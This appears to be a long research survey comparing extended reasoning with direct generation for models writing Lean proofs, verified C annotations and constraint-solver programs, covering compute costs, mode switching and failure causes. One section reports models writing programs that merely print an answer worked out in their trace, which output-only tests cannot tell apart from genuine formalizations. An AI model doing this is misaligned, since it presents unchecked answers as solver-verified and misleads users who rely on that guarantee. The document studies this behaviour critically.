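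The user wants to verify as many programs as possible, and accepted files are only a means to that. One attempt with thinking uses about as many tokens as ten direct attempts. It solves 27.44% of the older programs, while even 32 direct attempts solve only 25.19%. Xu and colleagues don't report a score for ten direct attempts, but their scores for 1, 5 and 32 put it between about 16% and 23%. Thinking therefore solves more programs with the same number of tokens, even though it uses more tokens per accepted file.

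Both results are correct, because direct generation solves the same programs repeatedly. Qwen3-32B made 32 direct attempts at each of 270 programs and produced about 547 acceptable files, but these covered only 68 programs (25%), with about eight files each. The average compute per accepted file counts all eight, although someone who already has one has no use for the other seven. If the programs had all been equally hard, ten direct attempts would have solved 48% of them and 32 attempts would have solved 88%.

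On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over a whole benchmark often improves much more slowly, following a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that this happens exactly when the distribution of per-problem success rates also follows a power law near zero. The slow improvement comes from problems that the model almost never solves.

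An average cost over accepted outputs leaves out the problems a model fails to solve. Erol and colleagues include them by calculating the cost separately for each problem. A problem the model never solves would have an infinite cost and make the average useless, so they assume that the user can hire a human expert instead. With that option available, the expected cost of solving a problem from AIME 2024 was $2.85 with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and $15.33 with the small model Llama-3.1-8B. For adding two-digit numbers, however, o1 cost about 400 times as much as the small model. These tasks involve no formal checker, but unsolved problems also add to the cost when a solver checks the output.

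Thinking doesn't always win at equal compute on C programs. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 43.08% of the older programs in five direct attempts and 30.31% in one attempt with thinking. The attempt with thinking averaged 1,957 tokens, so the five direct attempts used fewer tokens in total if they averaged less than 391 each. Xu and colleagues don't give V3.2's direct token count, but it was probably below that, since the two models whose direct output they measured averaged 208 and 221 tokens.

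DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.6 likewise solved more of the older programs in five direct attempts than in one with thinking. For both Qwen pairs, one attempt with thinking beat even 32 direct ones. The two groups differ mainly in how well they did without thinking. The DeepSeek models and GLM-4.6 succeeded on 17% to 25% of direct attempts, and the Qwen models on 6% to 12%. Difficulty also matters, since on the newer, harder programs V3.2 solved nearly the same share with five direct attempts (4.76%) as with one attempt with thinking (4.65%).

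### Direct attempts first, thinking for the rest

A user with a checker can combine the two modes by trying direct generation first on each problem and using extended reasoning only if the checker rejects the result.

If a direct attempt succeeds, it saves the cost of an attempt with thinking. If it fails, the user has wasted its own cost. On average, then, starting with a direct attempt saves money when

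p_D > (g_D + c) / (g_T + c).

This condition is much easier to meet than the one for using direct generation alone. If a direct attempt uses a tenth as much compute as extended reasoning and checking uses none, it has to succeed only 10% of the time. An average success rate is also less misleading here, because each problem gets only one direct attempt, so repeated successes on easy problems can't inflate the result. The calculation still assumes that traces are about equally long on easy and hard problems.

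DeepSeek's 7B prover would use about 46% fewer tokens on miniF2F if it tried every problem directly first and used thinking only on the failures, rather than using thinking on every problem. One direct attempt uses about 443 tokens and solves 55.5% of the problems. Sending the other 44.5% to thinking, at 4,488 tokens each, brings the average to about 2,440 tokens per problem. This approach would also solve at least as many problems, since each one that fails directly still gets its attempt with thinking. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the problems left over are harder and tend to need longer traces.

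Qwen3-32B just misses the threshold on the older C programs. Its direct attempts use about 10% as much compute as attempts with thinking and succeed 6.33% of the time. Starting with a direct attempt would raise average compute by about 4%, though it might solve a few extra programs.

One or two direct attempts are probably enough for the 7B prover. Seven more attempts after the first raise its score from 55.5% to 63.1%, so each solves, on average, less than 3% of the problems still open, well below the 10% needed to justify another direct attempt. This is consistent with the finding that eight direct attempts beat one attempt with thinking, because that comparison applies thinking to every problem, including the easy ones. Making one direct attempt and then thinking only about the problems it leaves unsolved uses compute more efficiently than making eight direct attempts.

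When the user doesn't know in advance how hard a problem is, each rejection makes it more likely that direct generation almost never solves that problem. A user who did know would have no reason to switch modes partway, since the mode that needed less compute per success would stay the better choice.

Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, study how to divide attempts among many problems. A common approach is to keep trying one problem until it is solved before moving to the next. In their example, with eight problems and 120 attempts, this approach uses up the remaining attempts on the third problem and never reaches the other five. Their alternative makes one attempt at every unsolved problem, removes those it solves and starts another round. They prove that, for independent attempts with the same model, no other allocation solves more problems on average, whatever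 the mix of difficulties. The advantage remains with an imperfect checker as long as its rates of false acceptance and false rejection add up to less than 1.

The proof supports the same order of work, although it doesn't cover a choice between modes. A first round of direct attempts at every problem solves the easy ones with little compute, and the user can then decide how much reasoning to use on the rest.

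Trying direct generation first and saving extended reasoning for the failures depends on the solver catching those failures. If the solver accepts a mistranslation of the problem, the search ends with a wrong answer and extended reasoning is never tried. The case for starting with the more accurate mode is therefore stronger when the solver misses more errors.

### Training the model to choose

Li and colleagues trained a prover to choose between direct generation and extended reasoning from the theorem alone. They first checked which training problems DeepSeek's 7B prover could solve directly, then built 15,000 training examples, each pairing a preferred response with a rejected one. The preferred response was the direct proof for problems the prover could solve directly, and the proof with a reasoning trace for the rest.

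The table shows results on miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem. In the second row, the prompt lets the untrained prover choose the mode.

| Version | Solved | Average tokens per attempt | Attempts with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always direct | 68.0% | 443 | 0% |
| Chooses, without training | 71.7% | 1,433 | 18.1% |
| Chooses, after training | 75.4% | 1,186 | 14.8% |
| Always thinking | 75.8% | 4,488 | 100% |

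After training, the prover scored almost as well as when it always thought, with 26% of the tokens (1,186 versus 4,488). Li and colleagues give the figure as 15%, but that seems to be the share of attempts with thinking. The training helped, since the untrained prover thought more often and solved fewer problems.

The full system also uses eight trained prefixes to vary its attempts, so it needs only 16 attempts. The version based on Goedel-Prover-V2-8B solved 84.0% of miniF2F, compared with 84.4% for the original model with thinking, and used about 12% as many tokens.

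These savings apply to a user who runs every attempt, even after Lean has accepted one. A user who stopped at the first accepted proof would use far fewer tokens in any mode. The scores for 1, 16 and 32 attempts imply that the 7B prover with thinking would average about 9 to 12 attempts per problem instead of 32. Most of those would be on the 24% of problems that it never solves. If the trained switch works as intended, it saves tokens mainly on easy problems, where this user already uses few. The saving would therefore be smaller than the table suggests, although Li and colleagues don't measure it.

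They also didn't compare their switch with the simpler rule of trying direct generation first. The switch predicts difficulty from the statement alone, whereas a failed direct attempt gives evidence of difficulty and uses about a tenth of the compute that thinking does. The switch would be more useful where checking is slow, or where the checker accepts too many wrong answers for a rejection to be a dependable signal.

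*Aristotle* (2025) describes a system from the AI company Harmonic that varies the amount of thinking within a single proof. The system produced complete formal solutions to five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It builds Lean proofs by searching over possible next steps, each consisting of one or more tactics. Before proposing a step, the model reasons in a hidden trace with a "dynamically set thinking budget". The trace isn't visible at later steps, but the model can also write comments in the proof, which are.

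This extends the idea behind EconProver, because even a hard theorem has easy steps. A search may propose many steps, so generating a long trace before each one would take a lot of compute. Harmonic also uses the budget in training to identify when a trace matters for proving a goal, so that the model learns only from useful traces.

Harmonic's evidence that informal reasoning helps comes from the model's comments. Its researchers forced the model to write them early in training, and it kept writing them later even though training rewarded only successful proofs. Harmonic takes this as confirmation that the comments improve the search. This is suggestive, but the model could also have kept writing them because nothing penalized it for doing so. In describing the thinking budget, Harmonic doesn't compare it with a fixed budget or with no thinking, so we can't tell how much of the system's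 success depends on it.

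## Do models try to solve the problem they were asked to describe?

Thinking has mixed results in translation, and one proposed explanation is that reasoning models are trained to reach answers. When a user asks such a model to describe a problem for a solver, it may search for the solution itself. This would waste tokens, could distract the model from the constraints, and might lead it to write its own answer into the program. Reasoning models often do search for the solution, but on scheduling problems this seems to cause few of their mistakes.

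In Ana and Ben's problem, a model describes the problem when it turns each busy period into a constraint. It starts solving the problem when it notes that Ana is busy until 12, tries a meeting at 12 and checks that Ben is free. This second step is redundant because Z3 will do the solving anyway. But the model has to find a Lean proof or an invariant for a C program itself, so a habit of searching should help with those tasks.

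### Solving in the trace

In *Large Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2026) labeled by hand 160 reasoning traces from the scheduling, trip and puzzle problems discussed earlier, ten for each combination of two models (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B), four problem sets and two target languages (Python and Z3). They called a trace sound if it dealt with the code and anticipated errors. They called it unnecessary if it tried to solve the problem but the program that followed still stated the constraints and searched for a solution, and spurious if it led to a program that only contained the answer.

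Fewer than 75% of Qwen3's traces and fewer than 50% of R1's were sound. Up to 90% of R1's traces were unnecessary, though with ten traces per combination, that figure may come from only nine traces. Unnecessary traces were also longer than sound ones, averaging 5,933 tokens versus 3,624 for R1 and 13,010 versus 8,537 for Qwen3. Some of this difference may come from harder problems, which could lead a model both to write more and to try solving the problem.

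Even with this extra work, writing code usually took fewer tokens than answering directly, although the paper's introduction says the opposite. In the paper's results, R1 used fewer tokens for code on all four problem sets, and Qwen3 did on three.

In one trip-planning task, R1's spurious trace led to a program with no constraints and no search. In the trace, the model considers sending the traveler to Rome on the first day, then rejects this because of a conference in Dubrovnik. The program just prints a finished itinerary (Dubrovnik on days 1–2, Rome on day 3, Riga on day 4 and so on).

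OpenAI's o3-mini did something similar for a 16-day trip to Bucharest, Lyon and Porto, but it used the program's comments to work out that the flights must be on days 7 and 13. The code prints an itinerary built from those two numbers. A model can therefore solve the problem outside its trace, so turning thinking off would not necessarily stop it from doing so.

*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), a much larger follow-up, covers 2,000 attempts by three newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. It counts a paragraph of a trace as solving if the paragraph assigns, tests or rules out values for the problem's unknowns. A language model labeled the paragraphs and agreed with a human on 103 of 110.

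By this measure, 85% of traces contained some solving, and solving took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. In 77% of traces, the model worked out a complete answer before writing the program, despite an instruction in the prompt to leave the solving to the program.

On meeting planning, solving the problem took up 38% of the average trace when the models wrote Python, but only 18–19% when they wrote for Z3. A Python program needs its own search procedure, so the model has to think about how to find a solution, whereas with Z3 it only has to state the conditions a solution must meet.

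### Answers that end up in the program

Most programs didn't use the answer from the trace. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) took something from it. Of these, 47 simply printed the answer. Another 88 computed an answer but had some of the trace's decisions built in, such as the order in which to visit friends. The other 28 ran a full search but arranged it to return the trace's answer.

Forty of the 47 printed answers came from GPT-OSS on meeting planning in Python, where it attempted 100 problems. A low overall rate can therefore hide a serious problem with one model on one task.

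When the answer in the reasoning trace was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed that answer was correct, compared with 32% of the 84 that searched independently. When the trace's answer was right, all 26 programs that printed it passed the test. Scoring only the output doesn't distinguish a program that prints the right answer from a real formalization. Users can't rely on the solver's guarantee when a program prints the trace's answer, because no solver has checked it.

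Of the 84 independent programs that followed a wrong answer in the trace, 37 still returned the same wrong answer. Amonkar and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may have missed subtler copying. Alternatively, the model may have misread the problem once and carried the misreading into both the trace and the program.

### Calculating by hand when a solver is available

On optimization problems, the model can often run code while it reasons, so the habit of solving a problem instead of describing it takes a different form. Tang and colleagues had four graduate students look for recurring flaws in 50 answers from Qwen3-4B-Thinking. They identified six main flaws, in two groups labeled distrust of code and lack of expertise in operations research, the field that studies such problems.

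| Group | Flaw | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of code | Solving by hand | Writes down a correct or incorrect mathematical model, then calculates the answer in words |
| | Fragmented code | Writes several small pieces of code instead of one complete program |
| | Redundant checking | Recalculates a result that the solver has already returned |
| Lack of expertise | No sanity check | Accepts a correct result without asking whether it is plausible |
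| | Wrong model | Misreads the problem or leaves out a constraint |
| | Wrong code | Describes the problem correctly but writes code that does not match |

In one example of solving by hand, the model had to assign workers to jobs. It wrongly concluded that there were only five combinations and began adding up costs without writing any code. In an example of wrong code, the model noted that shipments can't be negative but left this constraint out of the program.

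Tang and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro count these flaws across their benchmarks. Distrust of code was more common on easy and medium problems, including NL4OPT and MAMO-Easy, while lack of expertise was more common on difficult ones such as OptMath. This fits the earlier finding that thinking models did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on the easy benchmarks and better on the hard ones. Models may be more likely to do the arithmetic themselves when a problem looks easy.

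However, the shift is partly a result of how the flaws are defined. A wrong model or wrong code counts as a flaw only if it leads to a wrong answer, and hard problems produce more wrong answers. Gemini could also report at most two flaws per answer, so it may have left out minor errors when there were serious ones. Some flaws don't reduce accuracy, such as redundant checking, which wastes tokens when the answer may already be right.

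To correct these flaws in STORM's training traces, Gemini replaced the first faulty passage in a trace with a short hint, written as if it were Qwen3's own next thought. If Qwen3 was solving the problem by hand, for example, the hint suggested using a Python optimization library to "let the solver find the optimal solution". Qwen3 then continued from there, and Gemini could step in up to five times. The hints changed less than 2.6% of the tokens, made the traces shorter and raised the share of correct answers.

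The corrected traces were also better for training. Tang and colleagues trained one copy of the model on corrected traces and another on the original traces for the same problems, then put both through the same reinforcement learning. The first copy learned faster and reached higher accuracy. It also came to write more code and shorter answers, while the second copy's answers stayed wordy. In the 2026 conference version, Tang and colleagues add that training on corrected traces led to better final results on hard benchmarks than training on complete solutions from much stronger models.

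These experiments don't show how much of the gain came from getting the model to rely on the solver, because Gemini had the correct answers and its hints also corrected wrong mathematical models. In the one case that Tang and colleagues follow from start to finish, Qwen3 first answered 798.04 because it had allowed fractional orders of ice cream and sorbet. A hint about whole numbers led it to the correct answer, 10. The next two hints, which told it to stop rechecking, came after it had reached that answer.

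### Asking for a fast program as well as a correct one

A user can also invite a model to do part of the solver's job. Wang and colleagues tested two prompts on CP-SynC-XL, the benchmark of 100 scheduling, packing and similar problems mentioned earlier. In one they asked only for a correct program, and in the other they also asked for an efficient search, with techniques such as tight limits on the best possible value. They set reasoning effort to medium wherever that setting was available, so the experiment compares prompts, not amounts of thinking.

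The table shows the effect on programs that use Google's OR-Tools solver through Python. Each entry gives the percentage for the correctness-only prompt, then for the efficiency prompt. The scores cover the 2,565 instances that the reference solver settled in time.

| Model | Correct | Correct among returned solutions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.9 → 36.5 | 83.9 → 67.8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 70.2 → 71.1 | 89.3 → 88.7 |
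| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.6 → 72.2 | 87.8 → 88.7 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 returned slightly more solutions with the efficiency prompt, but many more of them were wrong. The other two models barely changed.

Wang and colleagues draw attention to limits that a model adds without proving them. A false limit can rule out the best solution or every solution. For example, the input to a bus-scheduling problem included a lower bound on the number of shifts. GPT-5.3-Codex, writing in MiniZinc, treated this bound as the known minimum, fixed the number of shifts to it and removed the instruction to minimize. Its success rate on that problem fell from 75% to 8%, because most instances need more shifts than the bound.

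Unproved limits can't explain most of DeepSeek-V3.2's loss, though. They appeared in 19% of its OR-Tools programs, where accuracy fell by an average of 6.7 points. That accounts for a drop of about 1.3 points averaged across all programs, compared with an average drop of 6.6 points per problem. The detection method was conservative, so the true share of programs with unproved limits may be higher than 19%. Wang and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3.2 fixed variables to wrong values and assumed symmetries that the problems didn't have.

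Doing some of the solver's work can also help. On a puzzle that asks for a knight's tour of a chessboard, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a program that built a tour using a well-known rule of thumb, then gave it to the solver. Accuracy rose from 7% to 57%. For all three models, programs that supplied a candidate solution this way did slightly better on average. The danger is greatest when the program forces the solver to accept the candidate. A bad candidate offered only as a suggestion may slow the search but can't exclude the right answer.

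### Whether solving causes the errors

Most of the wrong programs examined so far look like simple mistranslations, including most of the 80 failures from Amonkar and colleagues' first study. Wang and colleagues audited 750 wrong results from programs written with the correctness-only prompt and traced every one to a mistranslation. In 38%, the program left out a constraint from a long description, and in 36% it got the required output format wrong. In 16%, the model apparently matched the problem to a familiar type and used the standard description of that type. For instance, two models required a shopper to visit every city, as in the traveling salesman problem, although this problem let the shopper skip some. In the remaining 10%, the program misread special values in the input.

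*OPT-Engine*, a benchmark for optimization modeling, likewise identifies the formulation of constraints as the main bottleneck when a model works with a solver. But the reasoning trace could still cause a mistranslation, since a model that uses thousands of tokens to search for a solution might lose track of a constraint given at the start. To find out, researchers have to compare similar attempts that contain different amounts of solving, or change the amount of solving and measure the result.

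The follow-up by Amonkar and colleagues measured how many tokens models spent on solving and compared this with their accuracy. Harder problems lead to both more solving and more errors, so a simple comparison would be misleading. On meeting planning, the models spent 3,873 tokens on solving for the smallest third of problems and 10,971 for the largest third, while accuracy fell from 70% to 51%. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same problem and adjusted for the model and the language. After these adjustments, an extra 1,000 tokens of solving was associated with a 0.5-point change in accuracy, which is within the margin of error.

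Some solving might help. Attempts with no solving were 9 percentage points less likely to be correct, mainly because 25% of their programs crashed, compared with 12% of the others. Working through an example may help a model write code that runs. The trace's answer could also serve as a check on the program. Among the 84 independent programs that followed a wrong answer in the trace, about 47 returned something different, so a user who compared the two would have known that one was wrong in those cases, but not in the other 37.

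The researchers then tested four versions of the prompt meant to reduce solving. The first added a warning against working out and printing the answer, and the second added one against doing arithmetic with the given values. The third put five problems in one prompt. The fourth replaced every name, time and duration with a placeholder, so a model would read that Person1 is busy from T1 to T2. The program received the real values only when it ran.

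| Change | Tokens spent on solving | Accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Warning against working out the answer | −23% | +1 |
| Warning against arithmetic | −15% | 0 |
| Five problems per prompt | −62% | −5.9 |
| Values hidden | −97% | +2.6 |

The rows cover different sets of problems, so only large differences between them mean much. The warnings cut GPT-OSS's printed answers on meeting planning from 40 to at most 1, but the models kept solving in most traces. Putting five problems in one prompt shortened the whole trace by about as much as it shortened the solving. Accuracy also fell, which suggests that the rest of the trace was useful, although handling five problems at once may be harder for other reasons.

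Hiding the values is the most direct test, because a model can't calculate with numbers it doesn't have. Accuracy should have risen sharply if solving had been a major cause of errors, and fallen if the models had needed to solve the problem to write good programs. The change was small, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 5.9. The one large gain was GPT-OSS's on meeting planning in Python, from 66% to 82%. Many of the programs for that task had contained answers taken from the trace.

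Removing the solving doesn't reliably make extended reasoning use fewer tokens relative to direct generation. GPT-OSS wrote 31% less reasoning, but Qwen3.8-27B wrote 54% more, apparently because it tried to prepare for every value the program might receive.

Hiding the values also prevents a model from copying them wrongly, so a gain from fewer copying errors could have concealed a loss from not solving the problem. The researchers also tested hiding the values only on calendar and meeting problems, with thinking always on. They did not test easy optimization problems, where thinking models have done worst relative to direct generation and where distrust of code is most common.

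A better experiment would run the same model with thinking on and off on two versions of those easy optimization problems. In both versions, the program would have to read the numbers from a table when it ran, which would rule out copying errors. The model would see the numbers in one version and only placeholders in the other. In the cargo problem, for example, hiding the prices and capacities would stop the model from working out the $2,800 by hand, but it could still write every constraint. If thinking did worse than direct generation when the numbers were visible but just as well when they were hidden, the cause would be that the model was solving the problem in its trace.

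## Do long traces damage the output or narrow the range of attempts?

Solving the problem in the trace seems to cause few translation errors, so it is probably not the main reason thinking sometimes lowers a score. Researchers have suggested that a model may instead run out of tokens, lose track of the requirements, replace a correct draft with a wrong one, or make attempts that are too similar.

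Most of the evidence comes from ordinary programming, where unit tests check a model's code on chosen inputs and miss errors that only other inputs would trigger. Models have also been trained on far more Python than Lean or ACSL. These findings may therefore not apply to proofs or solver programs, and in several cases the formal experiments found the opposite.

### Cut-off answers and stray text

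A thinking model writes its trace first, so if it reaches the token limit before the trace ends, it produces no formal output. This failure comes from the experiment's settings, not from thinking itself. If truncation explains a thinking model's lower score, the extra failures should be answers that reached the limit, and a higher limit should remove them.

In *Think Less, Code Better*, a student workshop paper, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) prompted small code models to reason before writing Python. They put the comment "Think step by step before implementing" above each of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval and limited answers to 512 tokens. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct solved 64.6% of the problems without the comment and 49.4% with it. With the comment, its average answer grew from 227 to 339 tokens. Answers that reached the limit without a complete block of code all failed,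 and their share rose from 1.2% to 9.1%.

Ghoshal and colleagues estimate that truncation accounts for about 5 of the 15 points. Most of the loss came from answers that finished in time, of which 52.3% were correct with the comment and 66.7% without it. The researchers suspect that explanatory text competes with the code. But reasoning before coding can't be harmful in general, even for this model, and the loss may depend on the wording of one instruction. When they tried the comment "Plan your solution before coding" on half of the problems, the model solved 48.8%, compared with 47.6% with no comment and 34.1% with the step-by-step comment.

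It also disappeared in larger models. The 7B version scored 83.5% with the comment and 84.1% without it, and the 14B version scored 86.6% with it and 84.1% without it. Neither difference was significant. When the 14B model reached the limit, it had usually already completed a block of code. A model with a trained thinking mode always writes its code after the trace, so if it reaches the limit during the trace, it has produced no code. Truncation is therefore a more likely cause of some of the earlier results, such as QwQ-32B's Python programs, only 2% of which ran on one task, and GLM-5's poor results on long Lean files.

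A model can also finish in time but return output that the checker can't read. *IndustryCode* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on industrial programming problems in Python, C++, MATLAB and Stata, a language for statistics. Thinking helped some models and hurt others. Zeng and colleagues attribute the losses to overcomplicated solutions, which led to more syntax errors and invented functions, and to answers that mixed reasoning with the final code.

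The losses were more common than their overall scores suggest. Those scores give the four languages equal weight, even though the Stata test apparently had only about six problems, since every Stata score is a multiple of one sixth. The table shows the percentage of problems solved without and with thinking. The last column is recalculated from the scores for the other three languages.

| Model | Average of four languages | Average without Stata |
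|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 24.4 → 27.7 | 32.6 → 25.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 49.3 → 50.1 | 54.6 → 55.7 |
| Grok-4.1 | 45.1 → 53.6 | 49.0 → 49.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 40.8 → 47.0 | 43.2 → 46.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 55.9 → 49.3 | 57.8 → 49.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 46.8 → 37.6 | 51.2 → 39.0 |

Without Stata, three of the six models did clearly worse with thinking, and Grok-4.1's 8.5-point gain almost disappeared. The errors Zeng and colleagues found may explain why thinking helped so little here. Across the benchmark, 32.8% of failures were syntax errors and 30.2% came from misunderstanding the question, while only 8.4% came from faulty reasoning.

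Lean and Frama-C are at least as strict about syntax as a Python interpreter, so a sentence of reasoning left in the answer can make them reject a correct proof or annotation. But this kind of failure is easy to detect and often easy to fix, for example with a script that extracts the code from the answer. It is little evidence of whether the reasoning was sound.

### Losing track of the requirements

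A long trace puts thousands of tokens between the user's requirements and the code that should meet them. Lei, Che and colleagues (2026) suggest in *WebCompass* that this makes a model more likely to overlook some requirements, an effect they call attention dilution.

Lei and colleagues had models build websites from text, images or video, and an AI agent tried out each site in a browser and scored it against a checklist. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B built sites that ran slightly better than the instruct version's (63.9 versus 61.3 out of 100). But it scored lower on implementing what the user had specified (35.0 versus 42.1) and left out significantly more of the required features. The two versions of the smaller Qwen3-VL-30B had the same implementation score, which Lei and colleagues attribute to the smaller model's shorter traces keeping the requirements closer to the code.

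The scoring exaggerates the effect of a missing feature. Lei and colleagues combine the checklist items with a harmonic mean, which falls sharply when any one item scores badly. A site that earns full marks on nine 10-point items and nothing on the tenth scores 53, not 90. A seven-point drop could therefore come from a few extra omissions.

The two versions are also separately trained models, so the larger one may omit features for reasons unrelated to distance. Repeating the requirements after the trace, just before the model writes the code, would directly test whether distance is the cause. If it is, the model should then include the missing features.

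Omissions can also begin in the reasoning itself, and a case missing from the reasoning will be missing from the code however close the two are. Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, asked 21 people to assess reasoning from six models on 100 Python tasks. Incompleteness made up 44.5% of the problems they identified, mostly because the models failed to consider edge cases such as empty inputs. The reasoning averaged about six steps per task, so the omissions are unlikely to result from long reasoning.

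The formal experiments give little support to attention dilution. Feng and colleagues tested four models on Lean code padded with unnecessary definitions, and three still did better with thinking. Among the failures that Amonkar and colleagues checked by hand, wrongly stated constraints were much more common than missing ones. Wang, Song and colleagues did find that missing constraints caused 38% of the wrong results they audited, but they didn't compare thinking with direct generation.

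If the effect is real, it should do more harm in translation than in proof, because Lean rejects a proof that overlooks a condition it needs, but a solver will run a program that is missing a constraint.

Overcomplicated answers, however, could hurt program verification too. An unnecessary loop invariant is one more claim for Frama-C to prove, and a false one can make an otherwise good file fail. Xie and Wang saw this kind of damage in failed traces for Rust programs, but on Xu and colleagues' C programs, omissions were more common than unnecessary annotations.

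### Replacing a correct draft

A model may also find a correct answer early, keep reasoning and replace it with a wrong one. If so, stopping it sooner should raise its score.

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, tried to do this with Qwen3 and one other model. They couldn't simply cut a trace short and demand an answer, because the models often gave a wrong one. One problem was 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which equals −50. When forced to finish after the first tenth of its trace, Qwen3-32B answered 50. When allowed to continue freely from the same point, it answered −50 in all eight attempts. The title refers to this gap between the answers a model can reach by continuing and the ones it gives when forced to finish.

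Wang and Zhu's method therefore samples eight free continuations from an early point in the trace. If enough of them succeed, it returns the majority answer; otherwise it tries again from a later point. On HumanEval, this raised Qwen3-32B's score with thinking enabled from 64.6% to 78.2%. Wang and Zhu call this direct evidence that extended generation corrupts initially correct plans.

A simpler explanation, that the model got more attempts, also fits the numbers. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The last column comes from the four full answers that Wang and Zhu sampled for each problem.

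| Model | One full answer | Early-exit method | At least one of four full answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 64.6 | 78.2 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 64.0 | 77.6 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, direct | 82.9 | 90.2 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct | 74.4 | 82.3 | 90.9 |

In every row, the early-exit score lies between the scores for one full answer and the best of four. Selecting well among several full attempts could produce the same gain without early stopping. Direct generation also gained 7 to 8 points, although it has no separate trace to cut short.

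The selection may also have been unusually good. Wang and Zhu give a formula for deciding when to stop, which counts correct continuations. For code, these are the continuations that pass the unit tests. They note that a user without an answer key would have to rely on agreement between the continuations instead. If the HumanEval experiment used the formula as written, it used the same tests to help choose the answers and to score them.

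The method doesn't shorten the reasoning much, either. On a mathematics benchmark, Qwen3-32B's continuations from the first tenth of a trace averaged 1.05 times the length of the part they replaced, so the model had just as much opportunity to spoil a good answer as in the original trace.

Wang and Zhu's better evidence comes from that mathematics benchmark, where early exit corrected wrong answers from Qwen3-8B with thinking on 29 of 500 problems. They checked the original traces and found that the model had first reached the correct answer and then overwritten it. This clearly happens, but it affected about 6% of problems in this sample, and the count excludes wrong drafts that the model corrected by reasoning further.

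Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, compared the good and bad effects of the later reasoning. They collected traces from four reasoning models and gave Qwen3-32B both the full traces and versions cut at fixed points. Qwen3-32B wrote the final code with thinking off, so the conditions differed only in how much reasoning it received. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval Pro, a harder version of HumanEval in which the model must reuse one function to write another.

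| Source of the trace | First quarter | First half | First three quarters | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 72.0 | 74.2 | 76.2 | 76.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 72.4 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 76.4 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.0 | 75.8 | 78.0 | 77.4 |

Accuracy mostly rises as more of the trace is kept, although the last quarter adds little. Removing half of each trace lowered the score in seven of eight cases across the benchmarks HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, by up to 3.1 points. Huang and colleagues emphasize that no loss was statistically significant, but with 164 problems in one benchmark and 374 in the other, a real loss of two or three points could easily fail to reach significance. If the second half had done more harm than good, removing it would have raised the scores.

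Another of their rules comes closer to testing late revision. It cuts the trace shortly after the first piece of code that could serve as a solution, removing 31% to 46% of the tokens. The cut lowered the score in six of the eight cases and raised it in two, by at most 1.3 points. It should have helped if models often spoiled their first draft, so later revision seems, on average, to repair slightly more than it breaks.

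Xue and colleagues' results suggest that whether a model needs all of its reasoning steps depends on the difficulty of the task. When they cut 10% to 30% of the steps on tasks a model had solved, it usually still succeeded on standard tasks but did significantly worse on hard ones. There were only 14 hard tasks.

The two studies of late revision also got opposite results on whether thinking helps Qwen3-32B write Python. In Wang and Zhu's experiment, the model scored 18 points lower on HumanEval with thinking than without. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, thinking raised its average score over five runs from 71.1% to 76.5% on HumanEval Pro, from 3.5% to 7.9% on real bugs from Python projects, and from 68.1% to 69.5% on MBPP Pro, though the MBPP Pro gain could be chance. Huang and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens for the prompt and answer together. Wang and Zhu don't state a limit for full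 answers or say how many answers reached one, so truncation could explain their low scores with thinking.

A perfect checker would make late revision less of a problem. If a trace contains complete Lean proofs, a user can run every draft and keep any that passes, even if the model later rejected it. This works only if the model drafts in Lean. In the ProofNet sample from Ma and colleagues, the model discussed only the mathematics in its trace. With a solver, running the drafts helps less, because two translations of the same problem can both run and return different answers.

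### Attempts that are too much alike

The explanations so far concern the quality of a single answer. Thinking could also improve each answer and still hurt results over many attempts, if it leads the model to the same approach every time. A higher token limit wouldn't help, because the lost diversity would be a property of the model.

Suppose a model with thinking on solves one problem 90% of the time and another never. With thinking off, it solves the first 40% of the time and the second 20%. With one attempt at each problem, the average solve rate is 45% with thinking and 30% without. With ten attempts at each, it is 50% with thinking and 94% without. If thinking narrows the range of attempts, its advantage should therefore shrink as the number of attempts grows, and may eventually reverse.

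The idea that long traces narrow the range of attempts comes from research on training. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give correct answers that it could already produce occasionally, and doesn't teach it new abilities. In their experiments, as summarized in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), the trained models did better than their base models when given few attempts but worse when given many.

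*Rewarding the Unlikely* trained a Lean prover with an extra reward for correct proofs that the model had been unlikely to write. The proofs became significantly more varied, and the prover was competitive with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a 2024 model. Some of the narrowing therefore depends on what the training rewards.

Yue and colleagues' finding also comes from a different comparison, between models before and after reinforcement learning, whereas the two modes of a hybrid model share the same trained weights. The argument extends to thinking only if training narrows the range of attempts more in the thinking mode than in the direct mode. That is possible, since reinforcement learning often focuses on the thinking mode, as it did for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, but it needs separate evidence.

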